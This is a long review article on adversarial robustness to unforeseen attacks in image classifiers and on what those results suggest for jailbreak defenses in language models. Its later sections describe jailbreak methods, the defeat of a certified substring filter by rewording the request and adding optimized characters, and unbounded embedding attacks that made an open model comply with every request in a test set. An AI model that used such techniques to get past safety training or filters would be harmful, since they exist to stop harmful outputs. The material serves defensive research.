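# Robustness to unforeseen attacks in image classifiers as a precedent for language model defenses

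## Background: attacks, threat models and adversarial training in images and in language

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine learning model to keep working when someone alters its input to make it fail. Most of the early research concerned image classifiers, networks that take a picture and return a label such as "dog" or "ship". Since about 2023, the same concern has extended to large language models, which developers train to refuse harmful requests but which users still persuade to answer them. Defenders in both fields can train only on the attacks they have, but attackers can use new ones.

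### Small changes to an image

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed so that a model makes a mistake, though a person would still give it the original label. In the standard illustration, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy shifted each value in a photograph by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The picture looked the same, but the classifier, GoogLeNet, changed its answer from "panda" to "gibbon" (labels as given in the 2019 survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*).

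The attack worked because of the direction of each shift. For every pixel value, Goodfellow and his co-authors computed whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss, which measures how wrong the network's answer is, and moved the value that way. They explained the effect using a unit that multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If there are $n$ weights of average magnitude $m$, and every input moves by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum moves by $\varepsilon m n$. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a step too small to notice in any one of them can add up to a large change in the sum.

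Some rule has to limit the attacker, who could otherwise just replace the panda with a gibbon. Most work limits the size of the difference $\delta$ between the attacked image and the original, using one of three norms:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon,\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\delta_i^2}\le\varepsilon,\qquad \|\delta\|_1=\textstyle\sum_i|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon$$

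Here $\delta_i$ is the change to the $i$-th pixel value and $\varepsilon$ is the attacker's budget. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest absolute change, so the attacker can change every pixel value by up to $\varepsilon$. The $L_1$ norm is the sum of the absolute changes, so the attacker can use the whole budget on a few pixels. The $L_2$ norm is straight-line distance and falls between the two. For example, changes of 4, 3 and 0 to three pixel values have an $L_\infty$ norm of 4, an $L_2$ norm of 5 and an $L_1$ norm of 7. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small color photographs in ten classes, the usual $L_\infty$ budget is 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

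Many changes that wouldn't affect how a person labels an image exceed these limits. Sliding a photograph of a dog two pixels to the left changes many pixel values, some by a lot, but the dog is still plainly a dog. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) tested an elastic deformation, which moves pixels along a smooth field of small displacements, and an attack on the frequency values that JPEG compression uses to store a picture. Each such family of changes is a perturbation type. A threat model states which changes the attacker may make, how large they may be and what counts as success. It usually also states what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker can inspect the network's weights, while a black-box attacker can only send it inputs and observe its outputs.

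### Training on the worst case

Adversarial training means training on the worst inputs that an attack can find within a chosen threat model. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $x$ for an image, $y$ for its correct label, $L$ for the loss, $S$ for the set of allowed changes and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the data. The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the allowed change that makes the loss largest, and the trainer solves the outer minimum by choosing weights that keep the loss low even under that change. If the trainer drives the whole expression close to zero, hardly any change in $S$ will fool the network, whichever algorithm produces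 it, but this guarantee doesn't extend to changes outside $S$.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one update:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\big)$$

Each round moves every pixel value by a step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then moves any value outside the allowed range back to the nearest edge.

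For their CIFAR-10 network, Mądry and his co-authors used a budget of 8 and seven attack steps of size 2. For each weight update, the program draws a batch of photographs and adds random noise to each, within the budget. If a pixel value in a photograph of a cat is originally 100, the attack can move it anywhere from 92 to 108. Suppose the noise puts it at 103 and the gradient stays positive throughout. The first two steps bring it to 105 and 107. The third brings it to 109, but the projection returns it to 108, and it stays there. All the other values in the photograph change at the same time by the same rule. After the seventh step, the program feeds the attacked photograph to the network, still labeled "cat", and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on it. Because this changes the network slightly, the program computes the attack afresh for the next batch. Each weight update requires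 seven extra gradient computations, so this method takes roughly eight times as much computation as ordinary training.

The resulting network classified 87.3% of unmodified test images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture after ordinary training. Under a 20-step PGD attack, its accuracy was 45.8%, a large improvement over ordinary training, but it still misclassified more than half of the images.

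To test how closely PGD approximates the true maximum loss, Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times from random points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as a sign that no gradient-based method would do much better, but conceded that isolated points with higher loss might exist.

### Three meanings of "unseen"

When someone claims that a defense handles unseen attacks, the claim can refer to three quite different situations.

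The mildest case is a new input under a known attack. For example, a network trained on PGD-attacked photographs of some cats is tested on a PGD-attacked photograph of another cat. Even this is difficult. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained a network on CIFAR-10 and found that its error on attacked test images fell to 43.2%, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while its loss on attacked training images kept falling. Stopping training early avoids most of this rise. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) shows that this overfitting worsens as the perturbation budget increases.

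In other cases the attack is new but stays inside the trained threat model. The attacker keeps to the same $L_\infty$ budget of 8 but searches within it using a different algorithm. The min-max objective is supposed to cover this, so a failure means that the search during training missed some adversarial examples, or that the original tests used too weak an attack. Mądry et al.'s network held up when the attack used a different loss function, keeping 46.8% accuracy. Many later defenses did worse. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) combined four attacks into one test, AutoAttack, and ran it on more than 50 published classifiers. Accuracy was lower than published for all but two of them, and by more than 10% for 13.

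The hard case is an attack outside the trained threat model. A classifier trained on $L_\infty$ noise meets warping, or simulated snow, or simply a bigger budget; Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, report that robust models often overfit to one budget. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, separate this problem from that of new inputs. Let $S$ be the threat model in training and $T$ the one the attacker really uses. Write $L_S$ and $L_T$ for a classifier's expected worst-case losses under each, and $\hat L_S$ for the loss that the trainer measures on a finite sample. The loss that the attacker can really cause is then the measured loss plus two gaps:

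$$L_T=\hat L_S+(L_S-\hat L_S)+(L_T-L_S)$$

The gap $L_S-\hat L_S$ comes from new inputs, and $L_T-L_S$ comes from the change of threat model. If $T$ is a subset of $S$, the change of threat model cannot increase the loss, because the worst point in $T$ is also in $S$. If $T$ includes points outside $S$, a low loss on $S$ no longer bounds the loss on $T$.

Text classifiers have the same limitation. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) describes a spam filter trained on two ways of disguising a message, one that inserts visible characters and one that uses invisible ones. It came within 2.3 points of a filter trained on the full range of attacks when tested on other disguises of the same class, but its protection against disguises of a different class was much weaker and uneven.

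An unforeseen attack is one that the defense's designers neither trained on nor tuned against. The term goes back to *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), which defines it by what the designer knew and requires that the attack leave the true label unchanged. Dai and colleagues instead define it by sets, requiring that $T$ strictly contain $S$. These definitions can differ in practice. An attack unknown to the designers may still lie mostly inside a very wide training set, in which case withstanding it is less of an achievement than the word "unforeseen" suggests.

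### Scoring a model against several attacks

Testing outside the threat model means running several attacks, and there are two common ways to add up the results. Mean accuracy averages the model's accuracy over the attacks. Union accuracy is the share of inputs on which the model withstands every attack in the set. Suppose two models each face noise and warping on four images:

| Image | Model A, noise | Model A, warping | Model B, noise | Model B, warping |
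|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | right | wrong | right | right |
| Dog | right | wrong | right | right |
| Ship | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |
| Frog | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |

Both models have a mean accuracy of 50%. Model B's union accuracy is also 50%, but Model A's is zero, since an attacker who can pick the attack for each image always succeeds.

Real classifiers can look a lot like Model A. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) reports results for a CIFAR-10 classifier trained on $L_\infty$ noise. It kept 49.0% accuracy under $L_\infty$ attack, 19.2% under $L_2$, 4.8% under warping and 54.5% under recoloring. Those four figures average about 32%, but the union accuracy was 1.0%.

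### Jailbreaks and refusal

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. After safety training, it tends to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to give a harmful answer it was trained to refuse. Some jailbreaks use ordinary persuasion or role-play. Others translate the request into a language that is rare in the training data, encode it, or draw it in ASCII art. Optimizers can also produce jailbreaks. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) uses as its test case an attack in which a program tunes a 20-token suffix over 500 steps until the model stops refusing. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) ran five families of attack on seven models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, and the attacks that disguise the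 wording of the request had some success on every model.

Threat models from vision fit language models awkwardly. A limit on pixel changes makes sense for images because the attacked image is supposed to look fine to a human. But Jain and colleagues point out that nobody inspects the prompt, and that the context window gives the attacker practically unlimited room. They propose limiting the attacker's computation instead. They allowed their own attacker 513,000 model evaluations, and they estimate that such attacks take five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks in vision.

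The usual score is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, a standard benchmark for such attacks, define it for a harmful behavior $y$ and $N$ attack prompts $x_1,\dots,x_N$ as

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}c\big(f(x_i),\,y\big)$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the model's answer and $c$ is a judge that returns 1 if the answer carries out the behavior and 0 if it does not. With images the tester already has the correct label and only needs to compare. Here somebody must decide what counts as harmful, and the decision moves the number. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, gave the same 520 answers from one attacked model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to eight automated judges. One put the ASR at 1.9% and another at 7.7%; a human annotator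 arrived at 5.0%. Small differences in ASR between papers therefore mean little unless the judge is the same. An ASR for a single attack also has the weakness of any single-attack score, because a user with ten jailbreaks to hand needs only one of them to work.

### Training on what happens inside the network

A language model converts each token into a vector of numbers called an embedding. The embedding matrix holds these vectors, with one column for each token in the vocabulary. The network's layers then transform the vectors in sequence. The intermediate values are called activations, or latents, and image classifiers have them too.

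An attack can perturb a network's activations directly. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split a network into an early part $f$, which turns the input into activations, and a later part $g$, which turns the activations into an answer. An ordinary attack perturbs the input, producing $g(f(x+\delta))$, while an internal attack perturbs the activations, producing $g(f(x)+\delta)$. Latent adversarial training uses the second expression in the min-max problem and leaves the rest of the procedure unchanged. PGD still searches for the worst $\delta$, and the trainer updates the weights against it.

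Perturbing a language model's internal representations is more practical than perturbing its input text. A pixel's brightness can change slightly, but tokens are discrete, so an attacker has to search among separate alternatives, which is slow. Embeddings are continuous, and Xhonneux and colleagues (2024) report in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* that attacking them is orders of magnitude more efficient. Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), perturbs the embeddings, whereas latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs a hidden layer. The most similar method in vision, perceptual adversarial training (PAT), still alters the image itself and uses activations only to measure the size of the change.

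Many of the internal states reached this way correspond to no input that anyone could type. Casper and colleagues consider this an advantage, since such states may trigger failures for which nobody has yet found a prompt. They use the perturbations for training and do not expect a real attacker to have access to the activations. The idea of perturbing activations is about as old as adversarial training, and early results were mixed. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues perturbed hidden layers and found that networks with unbounded activations made those activations very large, so a perturbation of fixed size had little effect.

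### The question and three answers

Researchers hope that defenses such as LAT and CAT will resist jailbreaks that nobody has seen, and vision researchers have been testing a similar hope since 2017. There are three views on how much the vision results should change confidence in the language model defenses. The first is that models become robust only to the kinds of attacks they are trained on, so a model hardened against one family of perturbations should be expected to fail against the next kind of jailbreak. The second is that training on distances between a network's internal representations generalizes, because very different attacks look similar in those representations. The third is that jailbreaks are a different problem, with no small change to bound and no fixed label to preserve, so the image results are weak evidence either way.

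## The view that robustness stays with the attacks trained on

The training objective is one reason to hold this view, because the min-max problem counts errors only on changes inside the allowed set $S$. If a network can lower its loss on pixel noise by learning something specific to that noise, nothing in the training discourages it. If the view is right, a defense will work against the attacks its designers chose and much less well against others, which attackers are free to use. Kang and colleagues give the example of online advertisers, who perturb the pixels of their ads to get past ad blockers trained only on the previous generation of ads. Two studies by this group, from May and August 2019, supply much of the evidence.

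### Training on warped images

In the May study, Kang and colleagues measured how much training against one type of perturbation protects a network against others. They used ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer classifier, and full-resolution photographs from 100 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled pictures. The five attack types were noise bounded in the $L_\infty$, $L_2$ and $L_1$ norms, the JPEG frequency attack, and elastic warping. Each type came in six or seven sizes, each double the last, for a total of 32 attacks. The researchers trained networks against every type at a range of sizes, then tested every network on all 32 attacks.

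Every attack was targeted, meaning that the program picked one of the 99 wrong labels at random and searched for a change to the image that would make the network give that label. Causing a specific error is harder than causing any error, so accuracies in the two 2019 studies tend to be higher than in untargeted tests. The search took 10 steps per image in training and 50 in testing. Warping attacks are harder to optimize, so they took 30 and 100, and even then the researchers were not confident that the search had found the worst case.

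The warping sizes ranged from 0.25 to 16. Training on warping of size 4 or above generally made networks more accurate against warping that large, but less accurate against all the other attacks.

Results like this are easy to get wrong because warping and noise have no common unit. Nobody can say whether warping of size 4 is as strong as $L_\infty$ noise of size 8, and a tester who compares strong warping with weak noise will conclude that warping is the more dangerous attack. Kang and his co-authors demonstrated this by deliberately choosing mismatched size ranges, which made the $L_1$ and warping attacks look stronger than they were. To avoid this, they started each range at a size that barely hurts a network trained on it and ended it at a size that either lowers accuracy substantially despite such training or starts to confuse people. The warping result doesn't depend on how the sizes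 are matched, since the same extra training raised accuracy against one type and lowered it against the other four.

Robustness transferred better from some training attacks than from others. Training on $L_2$ noise gave slightly lower accuracy against $L_\infty$ attacks than training on $L_\infty$ noise did, but higher accuracy against every other attack.

### Scoring a defense against attacks it never met

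In the larger August study, called ImageNet-UA after the benchmark it introduced, Kang and colleagues trained 48 networks and tested them on eight attacks, adding fog, snow and Gabor noise (a striped texture) to the earlier five. The new attacks optimize the parameters of the effect, such as the brightness and direction of the snowflakes. Random snow hardly affects a classifier, but optimized snow does, even when the flakes are fainter.

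To compare results across such different attacks, the researchers defined a score called unforeseen attack robustness (UAR). For a network $M$ and an attack $A$ at six sizes $\varepsilon_1,\dots,\varepsilon_6$, it is

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

The numerator is the sum of the network's accuracies under the attack at the six sizes. The denominator is the sum of the adversarial training accuracies (ATA), the best accuracy the researchers could get at each size by training a ResNet-50 on that attack. In their summary for OpenAI, Kang and colleagues explain that a score near 100 means the network does about as well as a defense designed with advance knowledge of the attack.

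For warping, the six ATA values are 85.9, 83.2, 78.1, 75.6, 57.0 and 22.5, which add up to 402.3. Suppose a network trained on noise keeps 80%, 70%, 50%, 20%, 5% and 0% accuracy at the same six sizes. These add up to 225, so its UAR is 56.

Dividing by the ATA matters because the attacks differ greatly in difficulty. At the largest distortion size, a network trained on fog gets 64.7% of foggy images right, but a network trained on the JPEG attack gets only 1.1% right under that attack. An accuracy of 10% would therefore be poor against fog but very good against the JPEG attack.

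The overall score, mUAR, is the average UAR over six attacks: $L_1$ noise, warping, JPEG, fog, snow and Gabor noise. It leaves out $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ because defenders usually train on those.

### More training, less protection

The researchers trained networks on $L_\infty$ noise of increasing size, measured on the 0 to 255 pixel scale:

| Training size | Accuracy on unmodified images (%) | UAR against $L_\infty$ | UAR against $L_2$ | mUAR |
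|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 86.7 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2 | 46.4 | 54.2 | 30.7 |
| 2 | 85.5 | 59.8 | 64.4 | 36.9 |
| 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |

Up to size 4, training on $L_\infty$ noise helped against every attack. From size 4 to size 32, the score against $L_\infty$ rose from 72.1 to 88.1, while the average over the held-out attacks fell from 42.3 to 31.8. Even the score against $L_2$ noise, which is closely related, fell by more than 30 points. A developer who tested only on $L_\infty$ noise would have seen the defense improve for most of this range and would have had no reason to stop increasing the size. Kang and colleagues conclude that the networks had begun to fit $L_\infty$ distortions at the expense of generalization.

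Lower accuracy on unmodified photographs may also explain part of this result. That accuracy fell from 83.9% to 70.8%, and a network that misreads more ordinary photographs will probably misread more attacked ones too. But this can't explain the whole result, because the network trained on the largest $L_2$ noise had even lower accuracy on unmodified photographs, 68.3%, and its mUAR was 50.5.

The same table contains the main evidence against a strict version of the view. The mUAR was 14.0 with no adversarial training, so even the most overtrained $L_\infty$ network did more than twice as well on attacks it wasn't trained on. $L_2$ training did better still, with an mUAR of up to 50.7. It substantially improved the scores against warping, snow and Gabor noise, which look nothing like $L_2$ noise, and failed to help much only against fog. Training on $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ noise together took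 twice the computation and reached only 50.9.

So some robustness carried over to attacks the network was not trained on. Even so, for each attack the best network scored above 80, and often above 90, so a defender who trained on the wrong attack lost a lot of protection. The view is defensible if it says that training on one attack gives partial and uneven protection against others, and that training harder on that attack can reduce this protection.

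### A harder benchmark

In a later version of the ImageNet-UA paper, Maximilian Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues built a larger set of 19 attacks outside the $L_p$ norms and chose eight for the main test. Warping, JPEG, snow and Gabor noise were already in the 2019 study. The other four overlay wood grain, add colored polygons (the kaleidoscope attack), pixelate parts of the image, or shift the colors within horizontal bars. The new score, UA2, is the average accuracy over the eight attacks at a medium size. It isn't divided by ATA, so it isn't comparable with mUAR. The test uses all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

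| Network | Unmodified images (%) | $L_\infty$ attack, size 4 (%) | UA2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no adversarial training | 76.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| ResNet-50, trained on $L_\infty$ noise, size 8 | 54.5 | 38.9 | 10.0 |
| ResNet-50, trained on $L_2$ noise | 56.1 | 34.1 | 13.9 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, no adversarial training | 87.3 | 0.0 | 19.2 |
| ConvNeXt-base, trained on $L_\infty$ noise, size 4 | 76.1 | 58.0 | 22.3 |
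| ViT-base, trained on $L_\infty$ noise, size 4 | 76.8 | 57.1 | 25.8 |
| DINOv2 ViT-large, no adversarial training | 86.1 | 15.3 | 27.7 |

In the ResNet-50 rows, as before, adversarial training helps against unforeseen attacks and $L_2$ training helps more than $L_\infty$ training, but neither helps enough. All four adversarially trained networks in the table scored below 10% accuracy against the kaleidoscope attack. UA2 rose with the $L_\infty$ training size, from 6.4% at size 2 to 7.9% at size 4 and 10.0% at size 8, without the decline seen in the 2019 overfitting curve. But that decline, in mUAR, only became visible above size 8, so these figures are not enough to determine whether UA2 would also fall at larger sizes.

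The other rows count against the view that protection comes only from training on attacks. ConvNeXt-V2-large, a modern classifier, had no adversarial training and no resistance to $L_\infty$ noise, yet it beat both adversarially trained ResNet-50s on the unforeseen attacks. DINOv2, which was trained on a very large collection of unlabeled images, had the highest score in the table. That score calls for some caution because the eight attacks all search with PGD, and when the researchers replaced PGD with stronger $L_\infty$ attacks, DINOv2's accuracy against that noise fell from 15.3% to zero. They did not report a similar check for the other attacks.

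People could still recognize the attacked images. In a multiple-choice test, they labeled 91.2% of them correctly, compared with 95.4% of unmodified images. The best classifier's 27.7% is far below human accuracy, although people had the easier task because they had fewer classes to choose from.

### Where the image results stand now

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct recent test in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers against a single attack each and tested them on twelve. The network trained on $L_2$ noise kept 70.0% accuracy against $L_2$ noise and 0.8% against spatial warping. Its accuracy averaged 44.3% over the twelve attacks, but its union accuracy was 0.1%. For the network trained on $L_\infty$ noise, the average was 48.7% and the union accuracy 1.3%.

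Other recent papers report much better results on unseen attacks, but those attacks are usually closer to the training attack. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares 1,440 ways of adapting pretrained classifiers to six small datasets. All the classifiers were trained on $L_\infty$ noise and also tested on $L_1$ noise, $L_2$ noise and common corruptions such as blur and snow. On two datasets, one of everyday objects and one of satellite images, the best classifiers stayed above 80% accuracy in every test. Configurations that did well on one kind of perturbation also tended to do well on the others. This is good evidence that robustness to one norm can transfer to another when the pretrained network is well chosen. It is weaker evidence about warping or fog under an attacker's control, because nobody optimized the corruptions against the classifier. The best configuration overall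 averaged about 66% accuracy across all datasets and tests, including those on unmodified images.

*AMRM-Pure* (2026) instead uses purification, in which a generative model cleans up the image before it is classified. On CIFAR-10 it reached 65.1% accuracy against unseen $L_1$ noise and 73.6% against unseen $L_2$ noise, compared with 49.6% and 63.3% for an earlier purification method. Both unseen attacks were again norm-bounded noise.

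Classifiers still have trouble when only the size of the attack changes. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* reviews attempts to make one classifier work across threats, and reports that new training objectives improve only marginally on plain adversarial training and that larger models and ensembles become too expensive to deploy. Much of the field still trains and tests on one attack. For example, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) selected its robust ImageNet classifiers from a public leaderboard that ranks them by accuracy against $L_\infty$ noise of size 4. The paper's four main models had trained on the same noise.

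The pattern also appears in malware detectors. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) tests them against PGD, which makes small changes to every pixel of the detector's input, and MalGuise, which makes a few changes to the program itself while preserving its structure. Training on MalGuise gave no protection against PGD, and training on PGD gave no consistent protection against MalGuise. The paper concludes that it makes no sense to call a detector robust without naming the threat.

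### The case for expecting the same of language models

Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who has broken many published defenses, made the best-known version of this argument in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to AI alignment researchers. He began by noting that a language model that refuses a plainly worded harmful request may answer it when the user rephrases it, just as a classifier that recognizes a cat may label it guacamole after a tiny perturbation. Both models appear to work in ordinary use, but it is difficult to make them work reliably in the worst case.

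He then argued that images should have been the easy case, because researchers know exactly what output they want (the original label) and can test a defense with gradient descent, the same method they use to train it, applied to the input instead of the weights. Yet the field had, by his count, written over 9,000 papers in ten years and made very limited progress. In 2020, accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 had seemed to be rising steadily, and he had hoped it would be near 90% by the time of the talk, but it leveled off.

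Language models lack both advantages. Nobody can write down a function that equals 1 whenever an answer explains how to build a bomb and 0 otherwise. Attackers use a substitute, such as the probability that the answer begins by agreeing to help, but if that attack fails, another way of asking may still work. Since text is discrete, ordinary gradient descent can't search it directly. Carlini expected researchers to publish defenses that nobody could properly check. He advised his audience to avoid any problem that includes adversarial examples as a special case, because he said they would lose.

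Carlini's argument differs somewhat from the one in the two 2019 studies. The plateau he describes concerns attacks inside a fixed threat model, where the defender knows exactly what to expect. If defenders do badly even there, it is hard to justify optimism about unseen jailbreaks. But his evidence doesn't show how protection transfers between kinds of attack, and it would be just as discouraging if transfer were perfect.

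Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023) warn in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* that language model research may repeat the history of image defenses. Later tests showed that most of those defenses were flawed, often by using standard attacks that already existed when the defense came out. They say this happened partly because researchers were slow to adopt good testing practices. They want every language model evaluation to state a threat model that specifies which part of the prompt the attacker controls, how many tokens the attacker can change, whether images or audio are allowed, what counts as success, and whether the attacker works with text or directly with embeddings. The narrower these assumptions about the attacker, they argue, the more likely the defense is to break when someone loosens one of them.

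They tested this on a defense by Kumar and colleagues that came with a mathematical guarantee. The defense split a prompt into all its substrings and used a separate language model to check whether any of them was a harmful instruction. If an attacker took a harmful instruction and added a string of odd characters to disable the model's refusal, the original instruction would still be one of the substrings, so the filter would have a chance to catch it. The guarantee depended on the prompt containing a recognizably harmful instruction. Schwinn and his co-authors replaced the incriminating words with vague ones and used optimized characters to steer the model toward the harmful answer. The filter flagged neither part. This took them less than a day. They tested only a single example, which is enough to break a guarantee, and they acknowledge that this was not a full evaluation because the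 defense's code was not yet available.

They also attacked embeddings directly, with no limit on the size of the change. Llama 2 7B, an open-weight chat model, then complied with every request in their test set. This attack requires the model's weights, which anyone can download if the model is open-weight.

Neither Carlini nor Schwinn and colleagues discuss LAT or CAT in these works, but the argument applies to both. CAT trains a model to withstand limited changes to the embeddings of a harmful request. A jailbreak that translates the request, or wraps it in two pages of role-play, changes the number of tokens as well as their embeddings, and there is no reason to think that the result lies within the trained limit. On this view, changes within that limit are one more perturbation type, and training a model to withstand them gives no more reason to expect robustness to role-play than training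 a classifier on $L_2$ noise gives to expect robustness to fog.

### The reply: these are results about pixels

One objection is that this argument extrapolates from one method. The two 2019 studies trained networks on altered pixels and varied only the kind and size of the alteration. They did not test training objectives that limit how far an attack can move the network's internal representation. If poor transfer results from training on altered pixels, it may not apply to methods that act inside the network.

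Even the image results contain some evidence for this. Dai and colleagues also trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with $L_2$ noise as the only attack, adding a penalty on how far the noise moves the logits, the raw class scores that a network converts to probabilities. In their main comparison, accuracy against unseen spatial warping rose from 2.1% to 48.2%, while accuracy against $L_2$ noise stayed the same and accuracy on unmodified images fell by less than two points.

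They give a theoretical reason. Let $h(x)$ be the logits for an image $x$. For attack $j$, let $C_j(x)$ be the set of altered images that the attack allows, and let $r_j(x)$ be the farthest it can move the logits:

$$r_j(x)=\max\{\|h(z)-h(x)\|_2 : z\in C_j(x)\}$$

Let $L_1$ and $L_2$ be the expected losses under two attacks, with $L_1$ the larger. Then with high probability over a sample of $n$ images,

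$$L_1-L_2\le \frac{M}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(r_1(x_i)+r_2(x_i)\big)+D$$

where $M$ limits how quickly the loss can change as the logits move, and $D$ shrinks as the sample grows. If neither attack can move the logits far, the two losses must be close, however different the attacks look. Unlike the earlier analysis of unforeseen attacks by Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, this bound doesn't require one attack's set to contain the other's.

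Someone who thinks robustness stays with the training attacks can accept all of this and still object that the sum has one term for each attack, and a defender can directly reduce only the term for the known one. The bound does not determine how far the unknown attack will move the logits. The broader test supports this objection. With a weaker penalty and all twelve attacks, the $L_2$-trained classifier's union accuracy rose from 0.1% to 5.9%. The best union accuracy in that comparison, 8.4%, came from a classifier trained on $L_\infty$ noise with a penalty on how far random noise moves the logits, but accuracy against $L_\infty$ noise itself fell by about ten points.

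Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues also tested perceptual adversarial training on a 100-class version of their benchmark. It scored 26.2% on the eight unforeseen attacks, against 25.0% for the $L_2$-trained network and 17.5% for the $L_\infty$-trained one, and it was more accurate than the $L_2$-trained network on unmodified images. Also penalizing variation in the network's high-level features raised the score to 29.5%. On these attacks, measuring distance inside the network was only slightly better than measuring it between pixels with the $L_2$ norm.

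## The view that training on internal distances generalizes: image classifiers

Laidlaw and colleagues, who proposed perceptual adversarial training (PAT), had reported a much larger advantage for it on their own set of attacks. They accepted that a network becomes robust mainly to the changes it trains on, so they trained on a better set of changes. An $L_2$ or $L_\infty$ budget large enough to include a slight warp would also include very heavy noise, and a network trained on that much noise performs badly. Laidlaw and colleagues wanted a set that holds every change a person wouldn't notice, whether from noise, warping or recoloring. Since no person can judge every image during training, they used a distance computed from a neural network's activations in place of human judgment.

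If PAT works, the defender doesn't have to guess the next attack, as long as the attacked image still looks like the original. A visible sticker on a photograph leaves its correct label unchanged but alters how it looks, so PAT isn't designed to defend against it.

### From activations to a distance

The distance is called LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity). Richard Zhang and colleagues introduced it in 2018 after finding that differences between a network's activations track people's judgments of how similar two images look.

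To compute it, feed both images through a convolutional network, which slides small filters across a picture. Each layer outputs a grid of positions, and each position holds a list of numbers, one per filter, known as channels. At every position, divide the channel values by their $L_2$ norm, so that the list has length 1. Then divide everything in layer $l$ by $\sqrt{w_lh_l}$, where $w_l$ and $h_l$ are the width and height of the grid. Finally, string the values from all $L$ layers into one long vector $\phi(x)$ and take the straight-line distance between the two images' vectors:

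$$\phi(x)=\left(\frac{\hat g_1(x)}{\sqrt{w_1h_1}},\dots,\frac{\hat g_L(x)}{\sqrt{w_Lh_L}}\right),\qquad d(x_1,x_2)=\|\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\|_2$$

Here $\hat g_l(x)$ stands for the activations of layer $l$ after the first division.

For example, a network might have a single layer with two positions and two channels. The first image produces (3, 4) at one position and (0, 2) at the other, and the second image produces (4, 3) and (0, 5). After the first division, these become (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1) for the first image, and (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1) for the second. Dividing by $\sqrt2$ and taking the distance gives 0.2. The second position adds nothing to this distance because its activation more than doubled without changing the pattern across channels. Dividing by grid size gives each layer's part of the vector a length of 1, so an early layer with thousands of positions counts no more than a late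 layer with a few dozen.

Zhang's group also fitted weights to human judgments. Laidlaw and colleagues left the weights out because LPIPS matches human vision well without them.

### Searching for the worst image

PAT puts this distance into the usual min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{d(\tilde x,x)\le\varepsilon}L(f_\theta(\tilde x),y)\Big]$$

The altered image is $\tilde x$, and $f_\theta$ is the classifier.

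The inner problem is harder than it is for $L_\infty$ noise, because no simple projection brings an image back inside an LPIPS bound. The researchers' main attack, the Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA), therefore replaces the hard limit with a penalty:

$$\max_{\tilde x}\;M(f(\tilde x),y)-\lambda\max\big(0,\;d(\tilde x,x)-\varepsilon\big)$$

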